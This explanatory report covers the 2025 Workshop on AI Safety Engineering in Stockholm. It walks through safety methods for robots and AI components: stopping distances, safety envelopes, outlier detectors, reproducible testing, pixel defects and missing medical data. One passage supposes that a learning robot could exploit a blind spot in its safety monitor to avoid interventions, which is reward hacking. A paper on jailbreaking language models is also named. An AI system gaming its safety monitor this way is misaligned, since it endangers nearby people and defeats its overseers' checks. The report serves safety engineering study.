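# WAISE 2025: the eighth Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, Stockholm

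## What is WAISE, and what took place in Stockholm in 2025?

The International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering (WAISE) is a yearly one-day meeting about the safety of systems that contain AI, such as self-driving cars, industrial robots and medical software. It has met since 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, the International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security. The eighth WAISE took place in Stockholm on 9 September 2025, and its published proceedings contain nine papers.

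### A robot arm beside a worker

Safety engineering means finding how a system could cause harm, reducing that risk and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a robot arm might lift castings from a conveyor onto a pallet while a worker stands next to it and clears jams by hand. In the traditional order of work described in Dietterich's *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), engineers start with the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the machine is supposed to work. For the arm, these could be a particular conveyor, castings up to a certain weight, one trained worker and normal lighting. Engineers split that domain into scenarios (loading, clearing a jam, cleaning, repair) and look for the hazards in each. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the arm swinging towards the worker, whether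 or not it hits them.

Next they estimate the risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Suppose, for illustration, that the worker reaches over the conveyor 20 times a shift for 250 shifts a year, or 5,000 times a year. If the arm swings into the worker during one reach in 100,000, it will hit someone about once every 20 years, and a blow from a heavy arm could kill. Few factories would accept that, so the engineers reduce the risk. They could slow the arm down, which makes a blow less severe, or fence it off, which also ends the shared workspace. They could also fit a light curtain, a row of beams that cuts the arm's power when a hand breaks one of them. If the curtain fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed, the expected time between blows grows from 20 years to 20,000.

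That last figure depends on three assumptions. The arm and the curtain must fail independently, which they will not if both run on one controller and it crashes. Someone must have measured the failure rates on this hardware. The workers must not have taped over the beams. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and here it would have to cover all three assumptions.

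### What changes when the arm's behaviour comes from data

Now suppose a neural network uses camera images to locate the worker's hands and determine how the arm should move. The network is an AI component, which means it is part of a larger system and its behaviour came from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

The first problem is the lack of a complete specification. A light curtain can be specified in one line: if the beam is broken, the power is cut. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for recognising a hand in an image, which is why engineers use machine learning for the task. Without a complete specification, they have nothing definite to verify the network against. Mario Trapp, who chairs the association behind SAFECOMP, argued in a lecture at McMaster University that complete specification and upfront guarantees no longer suffice for AI-based systems and that engineers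 have to extend the older approaches.

The network is also opaque. An engineer can read the curtain's circuit diagram and work out what happens if a relay sticks, but can't do the same with a large table of learned weights. Opacity was one of the reasons for starting WAISE. In the first call for papers, the organisers singled out the combination of autonomy and inscrutability as a difficulty for autonomous vehicles, care robots and industrial robots that work with people (*WAISE 2018*, forwarded to a system safety mailing list by Faria, 2018).

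A model may also receive out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data it was trained on. If every training image showed bare hands, an image of a worker in orange gloves is such an input. The network will still produce an answer, which may be wrong. Such inputs also make the risk estimate less reliable. Engineers who measured an error rate of one in 100,000 on pictures of bare hands know very little about the error rate with gloves, and they may not have thought of gloves.

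Specialists broadly agree that the strain is serious. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a seminar report by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, says it is widely accepted that AI disrupts safety engineering methods. *The Need for Systematic Approaches in Risk Assessment of Safety-Critical AI-Applications*, by Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), covers industrial machinery, the robot arm's field. It describes substantial challenges for safety certification and for conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the rules that apply to it. These are expert judgements, not measurements, so they don't show how much more dangerous AI makes a given machine.

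Dietterich proposes keeping the old method and fitting machine learning into it, for instance by collecting training data scenario by scenario. He also proposes watching for anomalies and near misses while the system runs. A runtime monitor does this and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. On the robot arm, it might cut the power whenever the camera picture looks unfamiliar. Dietterich also treats design as never finished, so the people responsible keep changing the system after it enters service.

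This work is narrower than much of what is called "AI safety". In debates about advanced AI, the phrase often refers to whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, and whether people could still control it if it did not. With chatbots, it may refer to harmful text. A safety engineer starts from a stated use, a list of possible harms and a level of risk that somebody has to accept. That works best where harm is physical. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, says the need for safe operation is clearest in robotics and control, while for people using chatbots, or clinicians receiving treatment recommendations, safety is less well defined and depends on context. Two of the nine Stockholm papers, one on a diabetes predictor and one on language models, fall in these less well-defined areas.

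### The series from 2018 to 2026

The European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems founded the SAFECOMP conference in 1979 through its technical committee on reliability, safety and security. WAISE joined the conference on 18 September 2018 in Västerås, Sweden. SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018) lists the workshop's four chairs as Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García of the IT company Atos, Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath.

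WAISE is easy to confuse with two related workshop series, SafeAI and AISafety. SafeAI met with a large AI conference in Honolulu, and Espinoza, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues edited its papers in *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019). Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hernández-Orallo also helped to organise AISafety, according to CSER's *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019* (2019). Neither of them was on the organising or steering committee of the first WAISE, and the link between WAISE and SafeAI is Espinoza.

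The first WAISE covered a wide range of topics. Its steering committee included Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy, both known for work on the risks of advanced AI, and Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist who gave the keynote. The call for papers covered aligning the values and goals of AI systems, weaponisation and the trolley problem, as well as certification and runtime monitoring. Speakers presented seventeen papers in six sessions, each ending with a debate panel. Two sessions dealt with automated driving. Another, on "human-inspired approaches", included papers on the neuropsychology of human values and a psychopathological approach to artificial general intelligence. One paper, by Alexandre Moreira Nascimento and eight co-authors, was about the differences between the AI and system safety mindsets and their effect on autonomous vehicles.

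The second WAISE took place in Turku, Finland, on 10 September 2019. Zakaria Chihani, Simos Gerasimou and Guillaume Charpiat joined the organising committee, Theodorou stayed on from the first year, and Espinoza moved to the steering committee (WAISE, 2019). The sessions listed in SafeComp's *Conference Programme* (2019) were closer to ordinary engineering concerns, covering standards and certification, assurance, uncertainty, and the safety of autonomous systems. Trapp and Chihani gave the keynotes.

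The calls for papers changed in the same way. By 2024 the list of topics no longer included value alignment, goal alignment or weaponisation, and had added formal methods and the use of generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) in engineering safety-critical systems. The 2024 organisers still shared some of the wider field's interests. They asked for work on reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training measure without doing what its designers wanted, and on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose decisions are too numerous or too difficult for people to check one by one.

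SafeComp's *Conference Scientific Program* (2026) lists the ninth edition on 22 September 2026, a year after the Stockholm meeting, at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain. WAISE was no longer the only SAFECOMP workshop with AI in its title. Two new workshops were held the same day, one on over-reliance on AI in safety-critical domains and one on dependable AI in embedded systems, and the main conference had a session on the safety of AI-based systems.

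### Stockholm, 9 September 2025

KTH Royal Institute of Technology hosted the 44th SAFECOMP from 9 to 12 September. The theme, according to KTH's *SafeComp 2025* (2025), was managing safety when industry and society depend on a "software defined computing continuum", meaning software spread across embedded devices, local networks and the cloud. The workshops ran in parallel on the Tuesday, before the main conference. The organisers counted 198 participants across the conference and a record eight workshops, according to SafeComp's slides, *The 44th International Conference on Computer Safety, Reliability and Security* (2025). About 60% came from outside Sweden, and academia and industry were equally represented. The organisers gave no separate attendance figure for WAISE.

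Searches turned up no public call for papers, list of organisers, timetable or keynote for WAISE 2025. The nearest guide is the previous year's meeting in Florence. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2024) lists the organisers as Gerasimou, Avila-García, Chihani, Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin and Chih-Hong Cheng of Chalmers University of Technology. It invites full papers of up to 12 pages, position papers of up to 6, two-page proposals for talks, and papers by doctoral students on their dissertations. At least three members of the programme committee reviewed each paper under single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are but remain anonymous themselves.

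The three-reviewer rule very probably applied in Stockholm too. SASSUR (2025), a sister workshop on the assurance of critical systems that published in the same volume, promised at least three reviewers per paper. SafeComp (2026) set the same minimum for all its workshop papers and tied it to the publisher's guidelines. It is less safe to infer who chaired WAISE in 2025 or whether the list of topics changed.

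Koopman, who gave a keynote at WAISE in 2018, spoke on 9 September 2025 at SafetyNXT, a separate workshop from WAISE, according to Digital Futures' *Re-imagining Safety Engineering for Embodied AI Systems* (2025). Trent Victor, director of safety research at the robotaxi company Waymo, was the other SafetyNXT keynote speaker. Digital Futures' *SAFECOMP 2025* (2025) also lists Claes-Göran Gustavsson, a senior principal safety engineer at ABB, as a workshop keynote speaker but does not name the workshop.

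The main conference had three keynotes, one a day. On Wednesday, Marc Duranton spoke about the next computing paradigm, in which AI and the computing continuum meet the physical world. On Thursday, Sebastian Hallensleben described the emerging European system of AI standards. On Friday, Mary Cummings discussed what California's data on self-driving cars show about the shortcomings of academic research. The conference organisers reproduced two of Cummings's slides. One relates skill, rules, knowledge and expertise to uncertainty and marks where AI has blind spots. It separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance. The other is about the need for new ways to test AI systems that can respond differently to the same input. Hallensleben and Cummings also sat on a panel about AI and the law with Rafia Inam and Ibrahim Habli,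 who had both co-authored papers at the first WAISE.

### The proceedings and the nine papers

Törngren, Gallina and colleagues (2026) edited the workshop papers as *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2025 Workshops*, volume 15955 of Springer's Lecture Notes in Computer Science. The library record for *European Research and Innovation Projects in the Field of Dependable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a contribution to the book, lists the volume at 595 pages and dates it to 2025. The editors' entry has 2026, so citations of a single paper may differ by a year.

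Six of the eight workshops published in the volume, together accepting 43 of 61 submissions, or about 70%. This combined figure doesn't give an acceptance rate for WAISE itself. In 2018, the SAFECOMP workshops accepted 49 of 73 papers, while the main conference accepted 20 of 63. Erwin Schoitsch, who chaired the workshops, explained that their selection criteria differed because they encouraged work in progress and potentially controversial topics. If the same policy held in 2025, most of the nine papers probably present early results and proofs of concept.

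They fall under three questions:

- How can a machine stay safe when an AI component controls it? *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* concerns robots that work alongside people, *AURORA Networks* the detection of unusual inputs in real time, and *Safe Adversarial Control Through Interaction* the safety of control itself.
- How can a model and its data be checked before use? *A Modular AI Testing Framework for Trustworthy AI* is a proof of concept. *Does not impute!* deals with missing data in a model that predicts illnesses accompanying diabetes, and *Risk Analysis of One-Pixel Image Defects in Safety-Critical Deep Neural Networks* with very small faults in images.
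- Can generative AI help with safety analysis, and can it be made safer itself? *Uncovering Unsafe Feature Interactions in Vehicle Control Using Generative AI and Digital Twins* pairs generative models with simulated copies of a real system. *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* concerns diagrams that trace an accident back to the failures that could cause it. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* is about prompts that get a language model past its safeguards.

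## How can a machine stay safe when an AI component controls it?

Nobody can yet show in advance that a learned controller will always behave safely. Three of the Stockholm papers therefore deal with safeguards that work while the machine is running, the simplest of which needs no AI.

### Stopping in time

A robot can share a space with a person without a fence if it always stops before the two touch. ISO/TS 15066, a standard for collaborative robots, describes a way of doing this called "speed and separation monitoring". The system keeps measuring the gap between person and robot and compares it with a protective distance. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a sorting robot whose protective distance changes with its own motion.

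As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s and the arm needs 0.4 s to react and stop. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The arm moves too. If it is travelling towards the person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react and then brakes evenly over 0.3 s, it covers another 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 m. With 0.10 m added for sensor error, the stop must begin when the person is 0.99 m away. In general:

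S = v_p (t_r + t_b) + v_a t_r + ½ v_a t_b + m

Here v_p and v_a are the speeds of the person and the arm, t_r and t_b the times for reacting and braking, and m the margin for sensor error. At half the speed, with the same brakes, braking takes 0.15 s and S falls to about 0.59 m. Camilli and colleagues note that moving fast requires large safety zones, which get in the way of the collaboration. An arm that halts whenever someone comes within a metre can't do much work next to people.

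This sum does not depend on how the arm's movement is chosen, so it holds for a neural network as well as for a hand-written program, provided that the sensors detect the person and the brakes work.

The Simplex architecture generalises the idea. It pairs an advanced controller, which normally runs the machine, with a simple baseline controller that engineers have proved safe from a certain set of starting states, the "recoverable region". According to *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture*, switching logic hands control to the baseline controller if the machine would otherwise leave that region. For the arm, the baseline controller could brake to a standstill, and the region would be every state in which the person is further away than S. Inside the region, the advanced controller operates without restriction. The hard part is formally verifying the baseline controller.

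### From a list of risk factors to a safety envelope

A stopping distance protects only against collisions with people the sensors have detected, but a learned controller can fail in many other ways. In *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration*, Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) propose a method for identifying these risks and choosing safeguards against them. Three of the four authors work at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, and the fourth, Satoshi Otsuka, works at Hitachi, which commissioned the project. They say there is little research on safety architectures for AI that controls machines. Runtime monitors for perception, where a network interprets sensor data, have been studied enough for Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner to survey the work in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*.

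Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* sets out the steps, which follow ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk. The team started from a list of generic AI risk factors, which can make an AI function unreliable at any stage of its development or use. A made-up example is a set of training scenarios in which no worker ever bends down. The team then judged what each factor could do to the system in question. Bad lighting would stay on the list for a controller that uses a camera, but might drop off for one that gets the worker's position from pressure sensors in the floor. For the remaining factors, the team chose state-of-the-art measures that reduce the risk at run time and built them into an architecture around the AI function.

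The method's weak point is that a factor missing from the list gets no safeguard. Going through the factors one at a time could also miss two that are dangerous only in combination.

The architecture, called the AI Safety Envelope, builds on a 2018 paper by Weiss, Schleiss, Schneider and Trapp about using undependable self-adaptive systems in safety-critical settings. It implements a type of safeguard described in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. The envelope leaves the controller unchanged and adds self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures around it.

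Fraunhofer IKS names these three kinds but doesn't define them or list the individual measures, so these examples only illustrate what the terms might mean. On the robot arm, a self-protecting measure might limit the speed the controller can command when a worker is close. A self-monitoring measure might detect signs that the controller is in a situation unlike those it was trained on. A self-checking measure might compare each planned movement with the stopping distance before the arm makes it.

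### Ten thousand simulated scenarios

The team tested the envelope on a deliberately simple task. A simulated arm had to move a green cube to the position of a blue one without hitting a worker, who entered the workspace in different ways. A controller trained by deep reinforcement learning planned the arm's path. In this training, a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The method does not guarantee what the network will do in any particular situation, so the project needed an envelope.

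The researchers ran 10,000 scenarios in Webots, a robot simulator. They measured the safety rate, which is the share of scenarios that the robot completed safely, and the success rate, which is the share in which it finished its task. Both are necessary because a robot could stay safe by never moving, but it would not finish its task.

Each measure raised the safety rate when used alone, and using all of them together raised it more than any single measure. The team concluded that the measures address different risks and complement each other. This is a fair inference, because a second safeguard that caught only the same failures as the first would have added nothing.

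The success rate fell because in some scenarios the envelope intervened when the controller would have finished safely without help. Fraunhofer IKS considers such caution generally desirable and reports that the loss of productivity was acceptable, based on its statistical analysis. Its summary gives the direction of all these effects but not their size, and it gives no threshold for an unacceptable loss.

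Even a perfect record in such a test would leave much unknown about safety in a real workshop. If each scenario carries an independent probability p of harm, the chance of no harm in n scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So 10,000 runs without harm would rule out, with 95% confidence, only harm rates above roughly 3 in 10,000. Before it had a light curtain, the arm in the earlier example hit someone in one reach out of 100,000, which was already too often. Showing in this way that an arm does no worse would take about 300,000 runs without harm.

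The calculation also assumes that the simulated scenarios occur in the same proportions as real ones. Camilli and colleagues suggest using simulators to search for the worst cases instead. They would vary conditions such as the lighting, the person's speed (from 0 to 2 m/s) and the robot's speed (from 0.5 to 2 m/s). Because there are too many combinations to try them all, they would steer the search towards those that bring the person and robot closest together. This should find failures sooner than random sampling, though it doesn't by itself measure how often they will happen.

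The results also depend on the simulator, whose worker may move less erratically than a real one and whose brakes may never wear out. The same Stockholm volume includes a paper on how to validate simulators for safety-critical testing, according to the contents list on researchr, a bibliography site. The comparison between the arm with and without its envelope probably transfers to real machines better than either absolute rate does, because many of the simulator's errors affect both rates.

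Kreutz and colleagues write that their results "indicate" that the method produces effective measures, and they see it as a step towards using such controllers in safety-critical systems. Fraunhofer IKS goes further and says that the envelope turns an unreliable AI function into a dependable subsystem. The experiment shows only that the envelope made one controller safer at one task in one simulator. Establishing that it is dependable on a factory floor would require evidence from real sensors, brakes and people.

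### A robot that learns not to trigger its own safeguard

Unnecessary interventions are a bigger nuisance for a robot that drives through corridors than for a robot arm on a bench, because the mobile robot often meets people in tight spaces. *Safe Adversarial Control Through Interaction* (Rank and Trapp, 2026) addresses this case. A robot that meets someone at a bottleneck can swerve or slow down, but both take extra time. It can also signal early where it is going, so that it and the person can coordinate.

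This kind of coordination relies heavily on machine learning, which is hard to certify. Earlier designs therefore split the robot into a safety subsystem, which prevents collisions, and a "utility" subsystem, which does the task. Engineers can use machine learning in the utility subsystem because safety no longer depends on it. Rank and Trapp object that conventional safety envelopes restrict the utility subsystem so tightly that much of the benefit of machine learning is lost.

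They propose using reinforcement learning, with feedback from the safety system, to train the utility subsystem to influence an encounter early enough that the safety system doesn't need to intervene. Suppose a delivery robot has the same speed, brakes and margin as the arm in the worked example, so its safety system intervenes when a person is 0.99 m away. The robot and an approaching person close the gap at 2.6 m/s. If the robot signals its intention when they are 6 m apart, the person has (6 − 0.99) / 2.6, or about 1.9 seconds, to step aside before the safety system acts.

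The "adversary" in the title therefore seems to be part of the robot itself. Rank and Trapp are expanding on earlier work, most likely *Safety-Counter-Player* (Trapp, Herd and Frank, 2025), in which a "safety-player" intervenes only when absolutely necessary and a "counter-player" is otherwise free to pursue performance. Other roboticists use the word differently. In *Gameplay Filters*, Nguyen, Hsu and Fisac train a walking robot's controller against a simulated hostile environment, then block any action that would make the robot lose an imagined future contest. The opponent represents bad luck in the world, and the robot stays safe by beating it. In Rank and Trapp's design, safety mainly means not colliding with people, and the safety system remains responsible for that.

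This arrangement relies heavily on the safety system. A subsystem that learns to avoid interventions also learns to avoid danger if the safety system recognises every dangerous approach. But if the safety system has a blind spot, such as a low corner that its scanner can't see, training will also reward driving past people through that corner, because this reduces interventions too. That would be reward hacking. Engineers would have to look for blind spots more thoroughly than they would with a controller whose training doesn't reward finding them.

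Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that a robot's actions can change how people around it behave, which can invalidate safety guarantees that assumed the old behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot's signals lead people to hurry through the gap at 2 m/s instead of 1.6. They now cover 0.80 m while it stops, so the protective distance should be 1.15 m. A safety system still set to 0.99 m would act 16 cm too late.

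Rank and Trapp describe their simulation experiment as a preliminary evaluation of the architecture's potential. Their abstract gives no results, so for now the architecture is best treated as a proposal. Simulation has a particular weakness here because the robot would learn how to behave around people from simulated pedestrians. If these give way more readily than real ones, the trained robot will get stuck at bottlenecks that it handled well in simulation. If the safety system is sound, this would delay the robot but not injure anyone.

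### Recognising an unfamiliar input

A distance check doesn't detect when a controller's camera shows something that was absent from its training data. Outlier detection is meant to do this, and it is the subject of *AURORA Networks* (Zink, Grimm and Sax, 2026), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). AURORA stands for "Auto-associative Universal Real-Time Outlier Risk Assessment". KIT's library record for the paper has no abstract, so the explanation below covers auto-association in general, and AURORA's design, test data and results may differ from it.

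An auto-associative network learns to reproduce its own input. The usual version has a narrow middle, which holds fewer numbers than the input does, so the network can't simply copy. It has to pick up regularities in the training data. If x is the input, the first half of the network compresses it to a short code z, and the second half expands z into a reconstruction x̂. The outlier score is the reconstruction error:

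e(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

The error should be small on familiar inputs, because the regularities hold, and large on unfamiliar ones. Hawkins, He and colleagues used such networks in *Outlier Detection Using Replicator Neural Networks* to rank records in large databases by how unusual they were, with fraud detection as one application.

To turn the score into an alarm, engineers choose a threshold, typically by running the network on normal data held out of training. If one normal camera frame in 100 exceeds the threshold and the camera takes 10 frames a second, the robot will stop needlessly about every 10 seconds. Raising the threshold until only one normal frame in a million exceeds it reduces these stops to about one every 28 hours, but also lets more real outliers through.

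Some outliers get through at any sensible threshold. For example, a network might receive two numbers, the load in a gripper in kilograms and the motor current in amperes. If the training loads were all between 1 and 3 kg and the current was always twice the load, the network would learn to compress each pair to a single number, its position on the line where current is twice load. If the gripper jams and the motor draws 5 A with a 1 kg load, the closest pair on the line is 2.2 kg and 4.4 A. The error is 1.2² + 0.6² = 1.8, and the alarm goes off. But if someone loads 10 kg and the motor draws 20 A, the pair is exactly on the line, so the error is zero and the alarm stays off, although the load is more than three times the largest in the training data.

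*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) identifies this type of failure and proposes a second test, applied to the code z. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far z lies from the average training code, relative to how widely the training codes spread. If the training loads averaged 2 kg with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, the 10 kg load lies 16 standard deviations from the average, far enough to detect easily. Adding this distance often, but not always, improved detection in the experiments.

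Iversen, Taylor and Brown, in *Anomaly detection by auto-association*, had also found that these networks, though effective, tend to miss anomalies. Existing remedies trained the network on examples of anomalies, which may be hard to get. For example, staging pictures of workers in the path of a robot arm could endanger them.

*SENA*, by Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, observes that a model often handles unfamiliar images correctly, so a monitor that reacts to unfamiliarity will sometimes stop a machine that was working well. SENA instead looks for unreliable predictions directly, by comparing the activity inside the network with patterns recorded during training. AURORA has "risk assessment" in its title, but a safety engineer would need more than a reconstruction error to assess risk, because risk also depends on what harm could follow. A strange shadow on the wall can get the same score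 as a strange shape under the gripper, even though the possible harm differs.

The "real-time" requirement is also demanding. If the detector in the worked example took an extra 0.1 s to produce its score, the person and the arm would come 0.26 m closer in that time, and the protective distance would have to grow from 0.99 m to 1.25 m. Accuracy figures measured without a time limit don't reflect the effect of this delay.

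Benchmarks for outlier detection usually mix normal data with outliers that the researchers selected, often from another data set. A high score shows that the detector can tell those two collections apart. Nobody selects the outliers on a factory floor, so a developer can only learn how many the monitor misses by recording its decisions in service and having people check them, including the long stretches in which it raised no alarm. Zink, Grimm and Sax have since worked on the system around such a detector. KIT's staff page *Moritz Zink, M. Sc* lists *ARTEMIS*, a paper they and two colleagues presented in Singapore in November 2025, on responding to and tracking the inputs that reach a model in a safety-critical system.

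## How can a model and its data be checked before use?

Developers should find as many of a model's faults as they can before anyone relies on it, with safeguards that act while the machine is running as a second line of defence. Three of the Stockholm papers are about how to find faults before use.

### Letting an outsider repeat the test

With conventional safety-critical software, someone other than the developer can usually rerun the tests and compare results. In *A Modular AI Testing Framework for Trustworthy AI*, Pintz, Becker and Mock (2025) argue that there is no adequate way to do this for AI. Developers tend to build their tests into the framework they use to develop the model, so the tests and the model share the same libraries, settings and helper programs. An auditor who wants to repeat a test has to recreate the developer's whole setup. If the result differs, the auditor can't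 easily tell whether the model, the test or a library caused the difference.

Choices that affect the score can also go unnoticed in a shared environment. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 81 of the 100 people in a set of photographs, a recall of 81%. Of the 19 people it missed, 15 appear small because they are far away. If a line of code left over from training discards all such people before scoring, the recall becomes 81 out of 85, or 95%. Both percentages are arithmetically correct, but the higher one leaves out the people a fast car most needs to detect early.

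Pintz and colleagues at Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, propose a design pattern for testing workflows, which are chains of separate processing steps. They want each test to be modular, reproducible, automatable and auditable. They used the pattern to make a template for tests that score a model on a dataset, then applied the template to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find in an image.

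Their abstract doesn't list the template's steps, but a test that keeps the detector and the test code apart would go roughly like this:

1. The tester fixes a version of the test data, which consists of images and the boxes that people have drawn around every pedestrian.
2. The detector runs in its own environment, reads the images and writes its predicted boxes to a file, with a confidence score for each. The tester needs neither the training code nor a view of the model's insides.
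3. A separate program, in another environment, matches the predicted boxes to the drawn ones.
4. The same program calculates the scores, such as recall and precision (the share of predicted boxes that match a real pedestrian).
5. The workflow stores the scores together with the exact versions of the data, the model and the code, so that an auditor can run everything again or replace one part.

The matching in step 3 usually relies on "intersection over union", the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

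IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels too far right, they share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. The IoU is 0.6, which is a hit at the common threshold of 0.5 but a miss at a stricter 0.75. With a separate matching program, an auditor can adjust the threshold and see how the score changes without modifying the detector.

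*PARMA* (2024), an earlier paper by the same authors, sets out the architecture of a platform where model providers, developers of assessment tools and auditors can collaborate on automated, reproducible assessments. The Stockholm paper adds a working example, and its demonstration and code are public on the AI on Demand platform. The example shows that the separation is feasible for one kind of test on one kind of model. The abstract reports no trial with outside auditors and no comparison with existing test tools, so the saving in effort is still unknown.

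A test can be repeatable and still be a poor measure of performance. Running the invented detector on the same 100 pedestrians will give a recall of 81% every time, but with a sample that small, its true recall on similar streets could be anywhere from about 73% to 89%, with 95% confidence. If all the photographs were taken in daylight, the test doesn't measure how well the detector works at night, however often it is repeated.

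Regulation makes these limits matter more. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) describes a persistent gap between what the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems and the means of verifying that a system complies. Part of the difficulty is turning principles such as fairness and robustness into concrete tests. A modular workflow makes a chosen test easier to check, but it doesn't settle which test to use or what score is acceptable.

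### One bad pixel

Even a well-chosen set of clean photographs doesn't show how a detector will cope when its camera ages. Cosmic rays damage image sensors and leave "hot pixels", which show up as bright points. According to *Image Degradation due to Interacting Adjacent Hot Pixels*, these defects accumulate over a camera's life at a rate that depends heavily on pixel size. The empirical formula is roughly:

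D ∝ √ISO / p³

Here D is the number of new defects per square millimetre per year, p is the width of a pixel and ISO is the sensor's gain setting. Halving the pixel width gives eight times as many defects per square millimetre. A sensor with the same number of pixels then has a quarter of the area, so it develops about twice as many defects in total.

Krystian Radlak, Adam Popowicz, Michal Szczepankiewicz and Pawel Zawistowski examine such faults in *Risk Analysis of One-Pixel Image Defects in Safety-Critical Deep Neural Networks*. researchr lists this paper and *Does not impute!* without abstracts, so the details here come from earlier work by the same teams. The methods and results presented in Stockholm may differ.

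The pixel team's earlier paper, *Testing and Verification of the Deep Neural Networks Against Sparse Pixel Defects* (2022), explains why small faults deserve attention. Automatic checks or a human operator can catch a badly degraded image, but a few bad pixels may escape a human observer and still limit what the system perceives. This worries the team most in self-driving vehicles. The team generated such cases to simulate real camera defects.

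Much of the research on single pixels concerns deliberate attacks. In a one-pixel attack, someone picks a pixel and a colour to make the network give a wrong answer, and *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* notes that the tiny change makes the attack hard to detect. An accidental defect is less likely to cause an error because nobody chose its position. Suppose an image of a stop sign has 40,000 pixels and a bright spot at any of 40 positions would make the network misread it. An attacker who can search the image will find one of the 40 every time, while a randomly placed defect has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on one.

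An attack success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often a worn camera causes errors. It would be 100% for this network, and also for a network with one weak position or 20,000. Generated attacks find weak positions efficiently, but estimating how often wear causes errors requires testing defects at random positions, with realistic brightness.

Realism also depends on the stage of the camera's processing at which the tester adds the defect. Suppose the software shrinks the picture by averaging blocks of 16 sensor pixels. If 15 pixels in a block have a brightness of 50 and a stuck one has 255, the average is about 63 instead of 50, which is a faint smudge. If the software instead keeps only one pixel from each block, the defect disappears in 15 cases out of 16 and otherwise reaches the network at full strength. A tester who paints a white dot directly on the network's input assumes the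 worst of these outcomes.

Estimating risk from a rate of changed outputs requires several more numbers. A hot pixel stays in the same place while the scene moves behind it, so each new frame may produce an error. At 1 wrong answer in 1,000 frames and 10 frames a second, the invented network would err about every 100 seconds. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the next frame corrects them or the road is empty. But if 1 in 10,000 went uncorrected while someone was in the way, the car would endanger a person about once every 280 hours of driving. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers similarly judge how severe the harm from each hazard could be, how often the driving situation arises and whether the people involved could still avert the harm.

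Successive frames also look alike, so one wrong answer may be followed by several more. Waiting for three frames to agree therefore protects a car less than it would if the errors were independent.

*Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* includes a simple remedy, spatial smoothing, among the defences it compares. One form of smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of itself and its eight neighbours. This removes a single bright dot from an even background, but it also removes a distant light that really is one pixel wide. The camera's software can also locate a hot pixel by comparing frames, because the pixel never moves, and fill it in from its neighbours. This might not work against an attacker, who could change the pixel's position each time.

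### Filling in a patient's missing results

Imputation means filling a gap in data with an estimate. Neighbouring pixels are usually a good guide to a missing one in a photograph, but medical records offer nothing so dependable. *Does not impute!*, by Philippa Ryan, Berk Ozturk, Laura Fearnley, Tom Lawton and Ibrahim Habli, is about missing data in a model that predicts which other illnesses a person with diabetes may develop. Four of the five had already studied such a predictor in *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023).

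That predictor classifies a patient with type 2 diabetes as having a high or low risk of hypertension (high blood pressure), for instance within six months. The clinician considers this result, talks to the patient and decides on any treatment. If the predicted risk is wrongly low, the patient may go without medication and suffer a heart attack or stroke. If it is wrongly high, the patient may take unnecessary drugs, whose side effects range from a cough to angio-oedema, a severe swelling.

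The researchers trained the model on Connected Bradford, a database of real patient records from the north of England. Their extract had more than 42,000 rows, one per visit, and more than 14,000 types of clinical record. Care centres recorded different things and patients missed appointments, so each type was typically missing more than half its values. They narrowed the data to 20 frequent types related to diabetes.

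Discarding every incomplete row would still not have worked. If half the values were missing at random in each of the 20 types, the chance of a complete row would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and 42,000 rows would probably contain none. In practice, missing values cluster because a patient who misses a visit misses all its tests. Some complete rows would therefore remain, but they would over-represent the patients who attend most regularly.

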